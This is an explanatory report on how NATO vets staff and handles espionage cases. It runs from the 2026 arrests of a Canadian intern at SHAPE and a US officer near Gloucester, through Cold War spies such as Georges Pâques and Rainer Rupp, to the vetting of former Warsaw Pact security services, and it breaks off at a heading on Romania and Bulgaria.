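The NATO Office of Security inspects member states and NATO bodies, but it checks procedures, so it is unlikely to find a careful spy whose paperwork is in order. If a government ignores its findings, the Office can raise the matter with the Secretary General and the other members, but it cannot fine the government or cut off its supply of NATO documents.

The Office also coordinates inquiries into leaks. When a NATO secret goes missing, the government or NATO body that held it investigates, and the originator judges the damage. If copies went to 32 capitals, no single government can trace them all. The Office can ask each National Security Authority to check the people in its country who had access, but it depends on their answers. A government that suspects a spy in its defence ministry may search hard, or it may be reluctant to tell the allies what it finds.

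When the Office learns something damaging about a person, it informs that person's National Security Authority. If Maja's government does nothing, the agency can still decide that she no longer has a need to know and give her work that involves no classified papers. This protects the agency's files but leaves her clearance valid, so another NATO body that asked about her could still receive a clean confirmation form.

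NATO's options depend on who employs the suspect. It can dismiss its own employees, and it can ask a government to take back a seconded official. Members of national delegations normally have diplomatic immunity in Belgium under a treaty the allies signed in Ottawa in 1951, and only their own government can waive it. The treaty requires governments to waive immunity when it would obstruct justice, but each government decides for itself whether it would. NATO's civilian employees have a narrower immunity that covers what they say and do in their official capacity, and the Secretary General can waive it.

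| Step against a suspect at a NATO body in Belgium | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Stop access to classified papers | The NATO body |
| Suspend or withdraw the clearance | The home state |
| Search a home or make an arrest | Belgian authorities |
| Waive a delegate's immunity | The home state |
| Waive a civilian employee's immunity | The Secretary General |
| Prosecute | Belgium, or the home state if its law allows |

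The Office has its most direct control at the Brussels headquarters, where it devises security measures and makes sure staff carry them out. NATO can also expel foreign diplomats, as it did with Russian officers at their country's mission to the alliance. But it has no court of its own, so national courts convicted the officials caught spying for Russia since 2014.

### Counterintelligence in the military commands

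The Office of Security belongs to NATO's civilian staff. The military commands have their own unit, Allied Command Counterintelligence, which looks for spies, saboteurs and terrorists who target the commands' people and buildings. It serves the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, whose headquarters, Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), is near Mons in southern Belgium. A US Army unit, the 650th Military Intelligence Group, has long formed the core of Allied Command Counterintelligence.

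If someone leaves a safe open, an ordinary security officer wants to know which rule the person broke and how to prevent it from happening again. A counterintelligence officer also wants to know whether the person did it on purpose and, if so, for whom. That can mean talking to colleagues, comparing the incident with what national services know about foreign spies, and watching for a pattern.

The unit has no police powers in the host country. It can notice that someone at SHAPE is behaving strangely, but it needs the host country's help to find out whom that person meets in town or what is on their home computer.

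### The intern at Mons

In July 2026 a suspicion that began inside SHAPE led to an arrest there. The suspect is a Canadian woman in her thirties who had come to Mons about a year earlier as an IT intern, according to AsiaOne's *Arrested Canadian Nato intern suspected of spying for China, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. She came for six months and then extended her stay to a year. SHAPE takes 35 interns a year.

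SHAPE's internal counterintelligence service noticed the Canadian intern because of her behaviour, according to press reports summarised in the Globe and Mail's *What we know so far about the Canadian NATO intern* (2026). The summary doesn't name the service, but the description fits Allied Command Counterintelligence. A security official said that she had loitered around NATO's buildings and often asked hypothetical questions about breaches of security rules. Neither habit is a crime, and a new member of an IT department might ask such questions out of curiosity, but her behaviour gave SHAPE a reason to look more closely.

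SHAPE reported its concerns to Belgium's military intelligence service, and the case then went to the federal prosecutor. On 23 July, federal police from Charleroi searched the intern's home and workplace with help from computer-crime and forensic specialists (*SHAPE intern suspected of spying remains in custody*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A judge placed her under arrest the next day.

The prosecutors said they suspected the intern of spying for "a third country" and of belonging to a criminal organisation, according to ABC News' *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters* (2026). They named neither the country nor the organisation. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the country was China.

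Belgium and SHAPE depended equally on each other's cooperation. A 1952 protocol on allied military headquarters makes SHAPE's archives inviolable unless the headquarters waives that protection, so Belgian prosecutors cannot simply take NATO documents and read them in court. If a trial depends on particular secrets, the governments that produced them may also want a say in how the court uses them.

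It is unclear what the intern could have taken. A SHAPE spokesperson said there was no indication that the incident had affected the alliance's readiness, command and control, or missions. That does not rule out that information left the building.

*What we know about the Canadian intern accused of spying on NATO* (Trinh and Hanes, 2026) reports that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, Canada's domestic intelligence agency, vetted her before she started work. The reports do not give the level of any clearance she held, but The Globe and Mail thought a high one unlikely for an intern. Even a low clearance could be useful to a spy in an IT department, where staff may learn how a network is built and defended.

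Canadian journalists have identified the suspect as a former civil servant, though Belgian prosecutors do not name people under investigation. If the journalists are right, there was a warning sign on record, because Canada's Public Service Commission found in 2023 that the woman they identified had committed fraud in the hiring process for a job at the border agency (Winnipeg Free Press, *Poilievre says Carney must explain 'failed' screening*, 2026). She challenged the finding in the Federal Court and lost the following year.

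Under NATO's criteria, this finding would have been relevant to a clearance in 2025, though not an automatic bar. Canadian ministers have declined to discuss the details, so it is impossible to tell whether the vetters missed the finding or considered it and cleared her anyway.

The same woman had also worked abroad, at the European Space Agency's research centre in Italy and the World Trade Organization in Switzerland. The space agency told Reuters that its posts require only its standard staff screening, not a personal security clearance. A vetting officer in Ottawa could not have assumed that another organisation had already done the vetting needed for a clearance.

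Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, said that the government had failed to screen her. Even if the allegations are true, a foreign service might have recruited her after an honest and thorough check, so the arrest alone doesn't prove his claim. Prime Minister Mark Carney said only that Canadian officials had been involved "from the start", which may mean that the government knew of the suspicion before the arrest.

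On 17 August a parliamentary committee agreed to hold hearings on Canada's security screening, according to *MPs to examine Canada's security screening process following NATO espionage arrest* (Bronskill, 2026). The committee can question the responsible minister in public, which the NATO Office of Security cannot do. SHAPE said it would not disclose information about its own security procedures.

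Belgian courts repeatedly extended the intern's detention over the summer. A court later ruled that she could leave prison under electronic monitoring, but prosecutors said on 26 November that she would stay in jail until an appeal against that ruling was decided, according to The News International's *NATO intern suspected of spying remains in Belgian jail pending appeal* (2026). The case has not yet gone to trial.

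### The American officer at Gloucester

On 10 November 2026, British counter-terrorism police arrested Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, a 41-year-old US Army officer, near Gloucester in the west of England. He was serving at the headquarters of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a British-led land force that draws on 20 nations.

*US soldier assigned to NATO unit arrested in Britain*, by Burrows, Toropin and Melley, reports that the police suspected the soldier of assisting a foreign intelligence service and of obtaining or disclosing protected information. Both are offences under Britain's National Security Act 2023. The police said the case related to Russia, and the Kremlin denied any connection with it.

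The arrest resulted from a sting, according to a CBS News report cited in Inquisitr's *U.S. military takes custody of officer suspected of spying for Russia* (2026). According to *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified* (Miller and Cook, 2026), US officials said that Tyner had been speaking with British authorities without knowing it, and one said that no information was believed to have reached Russia. If so, the investigators may have stopped him before he did any harm. But these accounts come from unnamed officials on the investigating side, and Tyner has not commented publicly.

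FBI Director Kash Patel credited the bureau's Philadelphia and London offices, British counter-terrorism police, the British Security Service (MI5), and the two countries' military counterintelligence services. He did not name a NATO body. Allied Command Counterintelligence may have helped without public credit, but the evidence so far suggests that the home state and the host state ran the operation.

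The reports do not include what clearance the United States had granted Tyner or when it last reviewed that clearance. Army officials said he had been entrusted with sensitive information, according to ABC News' *US soldier accused of spying for Russia identified* (2026). A NATO official told Newsweek it was unclear what level of intelligence he could access.

Tyner had been a human resources officer since he joined the Army in 2008. An officer in that job may see few war plans, but personnel records could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach next.

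### Which state may try a suspect?

An Army official told Nieberg (2026), in *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*, that the original plan was for Britain to prosecute Tyner first and then send him home, where he could face a separate military case. But on 15 November, American officials asked for custody. They asserted that the NATO status-of-forces agreement gave the United States the primary right to try him. The allies signed that agreement in 1951 to settle the legal position of troops stationed in one another's countries.

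The agreement divides criminal jurisdiction over a soldier abroad according to whose law the act breaks and whom it harms:

- If the act is a crime only under the home state's law, only the home state may try the soldier. If it is a crime only under the host state's law, only the host state may.
- If the act breaks both states' laws, the home state has first claim when the offence is solely against its own property or security, or against its own personnel. It also has first claim when the offence arises from official duty.
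- In all other cases that break both states' laws, the host state has first claim.

An American soldier would therefore normally face a British court for robbing a shop in Gloucester while off duty, but an American court-martial for stealing from another American soldier on the base.

With spying, it is harder to decide which state has the first claim to prosecute. The agreement lists espionage and breaches of official-secrets laws among offences against a state's security, but the home state gets first claim only if the offence is "solely" against its own security. If an American offered Russia purely American documents, the United States would have a strong case. If he offered British plans, or NATO plans that British troops would carry out, Britain could argue that he had endangered its security too. The British offence of obtaining or disclosing protected information requires a purpose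 that harms the safety or interests of the United Kingdom.

The "official duty" rule probably doesn't help the United States much either. An officer may open a file as part of his job, but his job doesn't require him to pass it to a foreign service.

Britain could hand Tyner over without accepting the American argument. A state with first claim can waive it, and under the agreement it must consider "sympathetically" any request to do so from an ally that attaches particular importance to the case. Laurence Taylor, the head of Britain's counter-terrorism police, said that prosecutors had consulted the Attorney General's Office and the Americans before passing on the investigation. He called the decision "in line with existing international protocols", which could describe either a waiver or an acceptance of the American claim. A waiver is at least as plausible, given what the police suspected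 Tyner of and that he worked at a British-led headquarters.

The United States can still use the British evidence after the handover, because the agreement obliges the two states to help each other investigate and collect evidence. The handover also means that a British court won't decide how much to disclose about American secrets, although no official has given that as the reason.

If Britain had tried Tyner first, he might have faced two trials. The agreement stops a second state from retrying someone on the same territory for the same offence, but it would not have prevented a court-martial in the United States. ABC News noted that American troops convicted abroad can serve a sentence there and then face the American military justice system.

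The agreement lets a home state's military authorities try only people subject to that state's military law, which probably excludes the intern because she is a civilian. Belgium is investigating her under its own criminal law, and Canada's role is to assist.

NATO itself has no jurisdiction over either suspect. The 1952 protocol transfers some of a home state's rights over its forces to the allied headquarters where they serve, but it expressly lets the states keep the right to try them.

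British police announced on 17 November that the US military had taken custody of Tyner. Britain had not charged him, and Inquisitr reported that American charges were expected soon. His location was not known, nor was whether he had left Britain. He may also have had access to secrets belonging to the other 18 nations in the corps, but the agreement gives them no part in deciding where he stands trial. They will depend largely on the US and Britain to learn what he was prepared to give away.

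## How did Soviet-bloc spies get into NATO headquarters?

Georges Pâques, Hugh Hambleton and Rainer Rupp each got into NATO headquarters by taking an ordinary job there. All three were already working for Soviet or East German intelligence, so anyone vetting them had to uncover a relationship that both the spy and the intelligence service were hiding. The table gives the main dates and includes Nahit Imre, a Turkish official suspected of spying for the Soviet Union. The headquarters moved from Paris to Brussels in 1967.

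| Person | Recruited | Started at NATO headquarters | Came under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Pâques, France | About 1944 | 1962 | 1963 |
| Hugh Hambleton, Canada and Britain | Late 1940s | 1956 | By 1979, long after he left in 1961 |
| Nahit Imre, Turkey (suspect) | Unknown | 1967 | 1968 |
| Rainer Rupp, West Germany | Late 1960s | 1977 | 1993 |

### A French official with the wrong enemies

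Pâques was a scholar of Italian literature who worked for the French authorities in Algiers during the Second World War. A doctor he befriended there, a former agent of the Communist International, introduced him to the head of the Soviet mission, according to *L'affaire Georges Pâques* (Hautecloque, 2024). Pâques said he began passing secrets in the summer of 1944, after reading a message in which the British foreign secretary ordered General Eisenhower to continue the war eastwards and destroy the Soviet Union. No British minister could have given an American general such an order. Hautecloque wonders whether Pâques invented the story, fell for a hoax or talked himself into believing it.

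For the next fourteen years he had few military secrets to give. He moved between ministries and met a Soviet officer about once a month, usually outside a metro station. He also wrote some 200 character sketches of politicians, officials and journalists. These included details of their debts and their conduct under the German occupation, which the KGB, the Soviet security service, could have used for blackmail. In October 1958 he joined the press service of the secretariat that coordinated French defence, and in October 1962 he moved to NATO. France gave him a COSMIC clearance after what Hautecloque calls a rather superficial enquiry.

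A more careful enquiry might not have done much better. Pâques had never joined the Communist Party, and in 1951 he had stood for parliament for a centrist Christian party. He was a practising Catholic and held the Legion of Honour. He defended French rule in Algeria so openly that colleagues thought he was much more right-wing than he was, and nobody expected a supporter of French Algeria to work for Moscow. French investigators later found no sign that the Soviets had paid him, apart from a few restaurant bills. He spied because he disliked the Americans and thought they were likely to start a war, but many loyal French officials disliked them too.

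The ten-year enquiry that NATO now requires for a top-secret clearance would have gone back only to 1952, eight years after he started spying. It could still have exposed him through his meetings at the time, but only if someone had followed him.

Pâques was careless. At lunchtime he carried files out of the building and gave them to his Soviet contact, who copied them within a few hours. He refused to learn how to photograph documents or spot surveillance, but no guard ever stopped him. Colleagues told him more over good meals. Marcel Chalet, the French counter-intelligence officer who caught him, said that Pâques had handed over NATO's estimates of Soviet strength, its equipment forecasts for the next five years, and an indication of how far the Soviets could go in Berlin in 1961 before the West reacted. The Independent's *Obituary* adds the positions of radars in Turkey and intelligence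 reports on the Middle East and North Africa.

The investigation began with a defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who walked into the American embassy in Helsinki in December 1961. He did not know the names of Soviet agents in France, but he remembered documents they had supplied, including a NATO paper on psychological warfare written for the French defence staff. Chalet reckoned that Golitsyn's leads could point to more than 800 people, while the French counter-intelligence service had at most 700 staff. The psychological-warfare paper was a more useful lead because few people could have leaked it. Investigators cut the list to about ten names and then to four: three senior officers and Pâques.

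Chalet later admitted that he had put Pâques under watch first on intuition. On 10 August 1963 officers followed Pâques to a village west of Paris, where a Soviet diplomat soon arrived by car. The diplomat fled when a police car came through with its sirens on, answering a call about a family quarrel. Chalet still arrested Pâques two days later. Searches of his home found nothing, and Hautecloque thinks prosecutors could not have charged him without the fourteen-page confession he wrote that evening. The Independent reported that police caught him handing over papers, but this is probably wrong, since Hautecloque gives a detailed account and draws on Chalet's memoirs.

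A court sentenced Pâques to life imprisonment in July 1964, and he left prison in 1970.

Golitsyn defected ten months before Pâques joined NATO, so the leaked paper must date from one of Pâques's earlier jobs. The West already had the clue that would identify him when France sent him to NATO headquarters, but nobody had yet connected it to him.

### An economist on the staff

The KGB recruited Hambleton in Canada in the late 1940s, according to British prosecutors quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Spy trial professor 'dined with Andropov'*. He worked in NATO's economics and finance division in Paris from 1956 to 1961.

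The Boston Globe's *Canadian Faces British Spy Charge* (1982) describes him as a national of both Canada and Britain, and the trial reports do not mention which government cleared him. If it was Canada, the police would normally have carried out a "file check" and a "field check", the two parts of the process described in *This "Screening" Business*. The file check was simple, because the police had no file on most people.

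Canada had built this system after a royal commission on Soviet espionage in 1946, to keep communists and their sympathisers away from classified work. The RCMP's Cold War paper *Homosexuality and Canadian Internal Security* (published in 2025) shows that the police thought it had been a success. Hambleton did have some sympathy for the Soviet Union, which he felt had been an ally and had suffered terribly in the war, according to Ingram's (1985) review of a book on the case. Millions of people in the West had felt much the same in 1945, and a police file was unlikely to show which of them had acted on it.

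Accounts of how much Hambleton passed vary. He told British officers that he had handed over as many as 300 photographs of secret documents in four years. Ingram's review puts the number of NATO documents signed out by the end of 1959 at more than 80, and the number photographed at several thousand. Some of the gap may come from counting pages in one case and documents in the other, though Hambleton also had a reason to admit to less.

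The Royal Canadian Mounted Police seized spy equipment from him in 1979, eighteen years after he left NATO. The KGB had remained interested in him throughout. In 1975 its chief, Yuri Andropov, met him over dinner in a Moscow flat and, according to the prosecution, offered to finance a career in Canadian politics.

Hambleton admitted to Canadian journalists that he had given the Soviets information, but the Canadian government saw no grounds to prosecute him (NZPA-Reuter's *Canadian professor had admitted spying*). He then visited Britain, where police arrested him in June 1982. Most of the evidence came from what he told police in interviews. In court he first claimed to be a double agent who had fed the Soviets doctored papers on the orders of a Frenchman and a Canadian, but he dropped this story and changed his plea (Time's *Likely Story*). He was sentenced to ten years in prison.

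### A financial controller and a document clerk

Imre's case is less certain. He was the chief financial controller at NATO headquarters and had been financial counsellor at the Turkish embassy in Rome before joining the alliance in 1967, according to a Turkish newspaper report translated in the US Embassy Ankara's *Ankara Press Review* (1968). The Turkish press alleged that he was caught photographing documents in his Brussels office on 12 September 1968.

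Nine days later the Turkish authorities took him back to Ankara under arrest. Downton (1968) reported in *Philby May Be Behind Big Spy Ring in N.A.T.O* that officials there had announced a secret trial by a military court. The headline was based on the opinion of Turkish and Greek officers that Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had fled to Moscow, might have organised the spying. Downton's only evidence for this was Philby's years in Turkey and his knowledge of NATO.

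Neither report covers Imre's vetting. He had already worked for the Turkish government abroad as an embassy official, so it would have been natural for Ankara to trust him. If the allegation was true, the Soviets could have recruited him before he left Rome or after he reached Brussels. The check before his NATO appointment could have found something only if they recruited him before he left Rome.

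Imre's seniority gave him access to secrets, but a junior employee can have just as much access. Francis Roussilhe, a Frenchman who spied for Romania, was a document clerk at NATO. Need-to-know rules work less well for a clerk than for an economist, because the clerk's job is to handle other people's papers.

### Secretaries and their boyfriends

East German intelligence was particularly interested in secretaries, who typed, copied and filed papers for several officials. It sent male agents to start relationships with them. Ursula Lorenzen, a NATO secretary, was one of the women it recruited this way.

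SecurityWeek reports that East German agents seduced three women who worked at NATO in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the agents sold flowers in central Brussels. His girlfriend, who worked in West Germany's NATO delegation, gave him classified information. He fled the country when police arrested her.

A secretary in her position could have passed an honest and thorough check. If she met the man after her clearance, the investigators had nothing to find. If she was already seeing him, they would have had to look into him too, and a flower seller with convincing papers would not have seemed a likely spy. NATO asked staff to report contacts with people from communist countries outside their normal duties, but this did not help when the agent claimed to be from a non-communist country.

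These cases suggest that aftercare, the monitoring of staff after they are cleared, matters more than the original clearance. A colleague who saw a secretary copying papers she did not need would probably have been the first to notice a problem. Managers could also have limited the damage by giving each secretary fewer files, but this would have made the secretaries much less useful.

### Rainer Rupp, or "Topaz"

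German prosecutors called Rupp's espionage case the worst in NATO's history. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994) is the fullest press account.

In late 1967 Rupp was a 22-year-old West German student, active in protest politics. He told the court that he was 50 pfennigs short of a restaurant bill, and that the man at the next table paid the difference and started a conversation. The man later took him to East Berlin, where Rupp signed a pledge to work for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, and began his training.

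The Stasi then waited while Rupp studied in Mainz and took a job with a British bank in Brussels, according to Jungle World's *Geheimdienstlich beraten* (1999). In Brussels he met Ann-Christine, a British secretary at her country's military mission. She testified that she had been apolitical until he won her over. From 1972, under the code name Turquoise, she helped him smuggle documents to East Germany. The Stasi was therefore receiving material from the couple five years before Rupp himself joined NATO's economics directorate in 1977.

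#### What West Germany could have found

West Germany gave Rupp a clearance. The reports from his trial do not describe the check, but NATO's 1980 rules for a full background investigation probably differed little from those in force in 1977. They included most of the enquiries that NATO now requires for COSMIC TOP SECRET, and questions about travel to communist countries.

Most of these enquiries would have turned up facts in his favour. He had a degree and a respectable job, and his wife worked for an allied government, which had presumably vetted her too. His student politics might have raised a question, but protest was common at West German universities in the late 1960s, and his later job at a bank would have made his politics look like a phase. The most damaging facts were his pledge and his training, and East Germany held the records of both.

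The couple's money was a better clue, but vetting might still have missed it. Rupp said that he took no payment for his information, but prosecutors put the couple's income from the Stasi at more than $400,000, part of which they spent on a house in Brussels. The 1980 rules recommended asking about a candidate's credit standing and financial reputation, which identifies people with debts but may miss a couple with two salaries and extra cash. Much of the money may also have arrived after the clearance.

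#### What he passed, and how

Rupp took documents out of the headquarters, photographed them at home and put the films in cans of Tuborg beer, which he often left at agreed hiding places. He made a delivery every six to eight weeks, and the Stasi passed the material on to the KGB.

Prosecutors counted 1,737 documents that he had checked out between 1977 and 1989, or between two and three a week. Some were COSMIC TOP SECRET. They included:

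- plans for using nuclear weapons in a war;
- lists of troop strengths and weapons;
- descriptions of NATO's alarm systems;
- reports on military exercises and on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a defence against missiles.

He also supplied NATO's assessments of the Warsaw Pact, the military alliance of the Soviet Union and its satellites. The Los Angeles Times describes these as less sensitive, but they would have shown the Soviets which of their weaknesses NATO knew about, and perhaps which it had missed.

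An economist has no obvious need to read nuclear plans. Part of the explanation may be that staff in a political headquarters prepare papers together and cover for one another, so each can plausibly ask for a wide range of files. Prosecutors could count his borrowings exactly, which suggests that NATO had kept good records. Those records did not make anyone suspicious at the time because they showed a cleared official signing for documents in the approved way.

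#### Why it took until 1993

Nobody at NATO or in West Germany identified Rupp while he was working for the Stasi. When German officials opened the Stasi's files in 1990, they learned of an important source code-named Topaz. They could not tell who he was, because Stasi officers had destroyed or hidden many of the files that named their agents, and the officers later refused to give prosecutors the names.

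In 1993 Bernd Schmidbauer, who coordinated Germany's intelligence services, announced that he had obtained some of the hidden files, enough to investigate another 2,000 cases. Police arrested Rupp that July. The German government did not explain how it had got the files, but the magazine Der Spiegel reported that the CIA had recovered them.

Rupp confessed and cooperated to protect his wife, Ann-Christine. In November 1994 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to twelve years for treason. Ann-Christine, who had stopped spying in 1980, received 22 months' probation, and two Stasi officers accused of running him received suspended sentences. Because Rupp had been a West German citizen throughout, he could not argue, as other defendants in such trials did, that he had only obeyed East German law.

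### Did Rupp's reports help to keep the peace?

Rupp's admirers credit him with helping to prevent a nuclear war. In 1981 the KGB launched Operation RYAN, a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise NATO attack. The Churchill Archives Centre's *Spies, Secrets, and Nuclear Fears* describes evidence that the Soviet leaders' fear was real, drawn from research in the papers of Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staffs practised communicating in a war that ended with nuclear weapons. The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War*, an article built around Rupp's own recollections, says he gave the Soviets information that may have stopped them from mistaking the exercise for a real attack.

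Soviet leaders would have dismissed a public assurance from NATO, but they might have believed secret papers from its headquarters that contained no plan to attack. A spy who reports accurately can benefit an alliance that wants its enemy to know it is not about to attack.

There are also reasons to doubt that Rupp's documents reassured Moscow. He had been supplying them for about four years when the KGB launched RYAN, so the documents had not removed the fear by then. He left film in a beer can every six to eight weeks, which would have been too slow to calm an alarm that lasted a few days, unless he also had a faster channel. Plans for using nuclear weapons could have frightened a nervous reader as easily as they reassured one.

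Pâques had made a very similar claim twenty years earlier. He insisted that he had single-handedly prevented a third world war by urging restraint on the Soviets during the Berlin crisis, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had written to thank him. Hautecloque attributes this to naivety and megalomania. Spies who act from conviction have a strong motive to believe that they kept the peace, so their word is weak evidence. A Soviet record showing that leaders changed their assessment because of Rupp's reports would be better evidence.

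Klaus Wagner, the presiding judge at Rupp's trial, said the information would have been "decisive" if war had broken out. An attacker who knew NATO's alarm systems, troop strengths and nuclear plans could have struck when and where the alliance was least ready.

Wagner had examined the evidence of what Rupp passed, but his conclusion is about a war that never happened. NATO could have changed its plans, and Soviet generals would still have had to defeat its forces. "Decisive" is therefore a strong word, although the documents would plausibly have led to many allied deaths.

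Both claims can be true, since a document that reassures a government in peacetime can also help its army in a war. Rupp could not know how the Soviets would use the documents, and he could not control it once he had handed them over.

### Did NATO change its rules in response?

In March 1980, NATO's Security Committee agreed on amendments to the alliance's security policy. A NATO notice to holders of the document records the Council's approval, and the new pages are dated 5 September 1980. By then the allies knew about Pâques, Imre and Hambleton, but not about Rupp.

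The committee explained its main changes in an annex, which doesn't mention any spy. Several of the changes had little to do with people like Pâques. The committee replaced the term "Communist countries" with "countries with special security risks", partly because some members wanted this and partly so that NATO could add other kinds of state to the list. It also added Laos and Kampuchea (Cambodia) and clarified who could approve private travel to the listed countries.

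The first of two more relevant changes required thorough, periodic briefings on the danger of indiscreet conversation. These might have made Pâques's colleagues more careful about what they told him over lunch, though people are usually less guarded with someone who has a clearance and works down the corridor.

The second was a rewritten section on physical security. It listed "the spy within" among the threats that buildings and guards should deter, impede and detect. It required offices to protect their copying machines from unauthorised use, though neither Pâques nor Rupp had needed an office copier. It also required controls on everyone entering and leaving secure areas, but did not mention searching the bags of cleared staff on their way out, the measure most likely to have caught either man.

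The annex included no new check on candidates. The policy already called for close scrutiny of people who handled large amounts of SECRET material, and for employers to consider clearing messengers and night guards as if they were entitled to read the papers around them. These rules suited a case like Roussilhe's, but they could work only if his home state found something in his past.

The rules on relationships had a similar weakness. Many of the criteria for refusing a clearance also applied to a candidate's spouse, and a sympathetic association with a foreign agent counted against the candidate. An unmarried secretary's boyfriend therefore mattered only if investigators already knew he was an agent.

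Renewals also relied heavily on records, much as they do now. Rupp was a productive official with no known offences, so a search of Belgian and West German files would probably have turned up nothing new. He kept taking documents home for nine years after the revision, until the Berlin Wall fell.

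## How were former Warsaw Pact security services vetted before joining?

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. All six had been part of the Warsaw Pact, and their security services had worked with the KGB for decades. Each NATO member grants security clearances to its own nationals, so the allies would have to rely on confirmation forms from governments that still employed officers of the old services.

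Some officers in the former Warsaw Pact services had trained in the Soviet Union or run operations with Soviet colleagues. A Moscow-based computer system had pooled the bloc's intelligence on its opponents. Poland abolished its communist secret police in 1990, but its services kept a special communications link with Moscow until the end of 1991, according to *A Polish Model of the Intelligence Service Reform in 1990* (Polak and Galij-Skarbińska, 2017).

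### What NATO asked of candidates

NATO published its Membership Action Plan for later candidates in April 1999, a month after the first three former Warsaw Pact countries joined. It expected candidates to have "sufficient safeguards and procedures" for the most sensitive information by the time they joined. NATO offered them courses on vetting, guarding buildings and handling documents, and its Security Committee could meet with them when it saw a need.

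New members were expected to sign the 1997 security agreement, so each needed a National Security Authority and had to clear its nationals to NATO's standards. In practice, they also needed a secrecy law and registries, the offices that record where each NATO document goes. The NATO Office of Security could inspect these arrangements.

Candidates took the demand for secrecy laws seriously. Bulgaria and Romania both passed theirs in April 2002, seven months before the NATO summit that would decide on invitations. A Romanian intelligence colonel reportedly told senators that Brussels might turn critical if they missed a 16 April deadline.

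The plan does not specify which officers a candidate should dismiss. It calls the choices candidates make after receiving NATO's advice "national decisions", and it states that the issues it lists are not criteria for membership. NATO already left such decisions to its members and did the same for candidates.

Allies were more willing to defend the offices that did the vetting. In 2003 the Slovak prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, tried twice to get his cabinet to dismiss Ján Mojžiš, the head of the country's vetting office. American and British diplomats supported the office, and the head of the NATO Office of Security visited Bratislava during the dispute, according to RFE/RL (2003), a US-funded broadcaster. Several thousand Slovaks in important posts still needed vetting before accession. A Slovak commentator, Peter Javurek, thought Slovakia could end up partly isolated inside NATO if allies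 lost trust in the process.

The candidates made very different choices about their old services:

| Country | Main measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Committees examined 14,034 secret police officers in 1990 and failed 3,595 | No formal vetting of military intelligence |
| Czech Republic | A 1991 law barred secret police officers and their registered informers from many state posts | Informers who were never registered |
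| Slovakia | Inherited the same law | No ministry could apply it |
| Hungary | Officials who had served over a year in Moscow could not rise above department head | The rule ended in 2002 |
| Romania | Criteria issued in 2002 denied NATO secrets to people with a proven role in repression | Other service in the secret police was not a bar |

### Poland

In the late 1980s the Polish secret police, the Security Service, had about 24,300 officers, according to *Transformation of State Security and Intelligence Services in Poland* (2021). In April 1990 parliament abolished the service and discharged them all. Those over 55 had to retire. The others could apply to work in the police or in the new Office for State Protection, which took over intelligence and counterintelligence, but first they had to satisfy a "verification" committee.

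By the end of July the committees had passed 8,658 of the 14,034 officers they examined. Of the 5,376 they rejected, 4,771 appealed to a central committee, which passed another 1,781. In total, 10,439 officers passed and 3,595 failed. At most half of those who passed found a job in the new Office, according to Bereszyński (2025), in *Koniec imperium MSW*, a review of Tomasz Kozłowski's history of the reform.

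About 40% of the old staff never went before a vetting committee, so more officers left by retiring or not applying than by failing the vetting. Those who never went before a committee included most of the managers who had led the fight against the political opposition and the Catholic Church.

The committees asked whether an officer had broken the law, violated anyone's rights or dignity, or used the job for personal gain. They started without detailed national guidelines, and the share they rejected ranged from 8% in Gdańsk, the birthplace of the Solidarity movement, to 80% elsewhere. Rejection rates were highest in regions with little opposition, where officers had had fewer people to persecute.

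A more serious weakness for NATO was that the verification ignored training in the Soviet Union and joint operations with the KGB, as Polak and Galij-Skarbińska found. An officer who had spent his career working with Soviet intelligence against the West could pass if he had left Polish dissidents alone. Almost 90% of the new Office's first managers came from the old service. In 1996, three years before Poland joined NATO, former secret police officers still made up about half of the staff.

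The reformers knew they were taking a risk. Andrzej Milczanowski, who took over the Office in August 1990, later argued that Poland had needed a working service immediately. It took at least five years to train an intelligence officer, and Soviet troops were still stationed in the country.

Western governments may also have wanted existing officers to stay. Polish intelligence officers had been very helpful to the United States in 1989 and 1990, and Bereszyński wonders whether foreign interests helped them keep their jobs.

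Polish military intelligence was not subject to even this imperfect check. About 1,000 of its officers, some 40% of the total, left or were dismissed in 1990, but no committee examined those who stayed. The service operated until 2006, seven years after Poland joined NATO. Individual officers would still have needed clearances to read NATO papers, but the state issuing them had never formally examined the service's communist-era staff.

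### Czechoslovakia and its successors

Czechoslovakia barred people from certain posts by law, a practice known as lustration. Kosař (2008), in *Lustration and Lapse of Time*, explains that the main law, passed in October 1991, has two lists. The first names the protected posts, including senior jobs in ministries, the army, the police and state-owned companies. The second names the past roles that disqualify a person from them, such as officer or informer of the StB, the Czechoslovak secret police, or high official of the Communist Party. Ordinary party members are not affected.

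The Czech Interior Ministry checks its records and issues a certificate. A person whose certificate shows a disqualifying role cannot take or keep a protected post, whatever they did in that role and however they have behaved since. Polish committees could weigh an officer's whole record, but Czech officials could not. The Czech law does not apply to elected politicians.

Parliament meant the law to last five years but extended it in 1995 and made it permanent in 2000, overriding President Václav Havel's veto both times. Havel, a former dissident whom the StB had persecuted, thought the law suited only a revolutionary period and objected to any trace of collective guilt.

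Before the law, screening was improvised. The dissidents who took charge of the Interior Ministry in 1990 knew little about how the StB worked, so they brought back officers who had served in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Tomek's *Evidence a svazky Státní bezpečnosti v polistopadové politice* (2021). One of these officers, Viliam Ciklamini, became first deputy to the federal interior minister. He had left the StB in 1970 as a major in an intelligence section that dealt with Western Europe and NATO.

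Ciklamini used an StB file to discredit Ján Budaj, a leader of the Slovak democracy movement, and openly admitted blocking Budaj's appointment to a post. The public could not read the file at the time, so Ciklamini could quote from it selectively. Tomek found no proof in the surviving file that Budaj had reported on anyone.

After Czechoslovakia split in 1993, lustration continued in the Czech Republic but lapsed in Slovakia, where no ministry had the authority to issue certificates. NATO admitted both countries, which had shared a secret police force under communism.

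### Romania and Bulgaria

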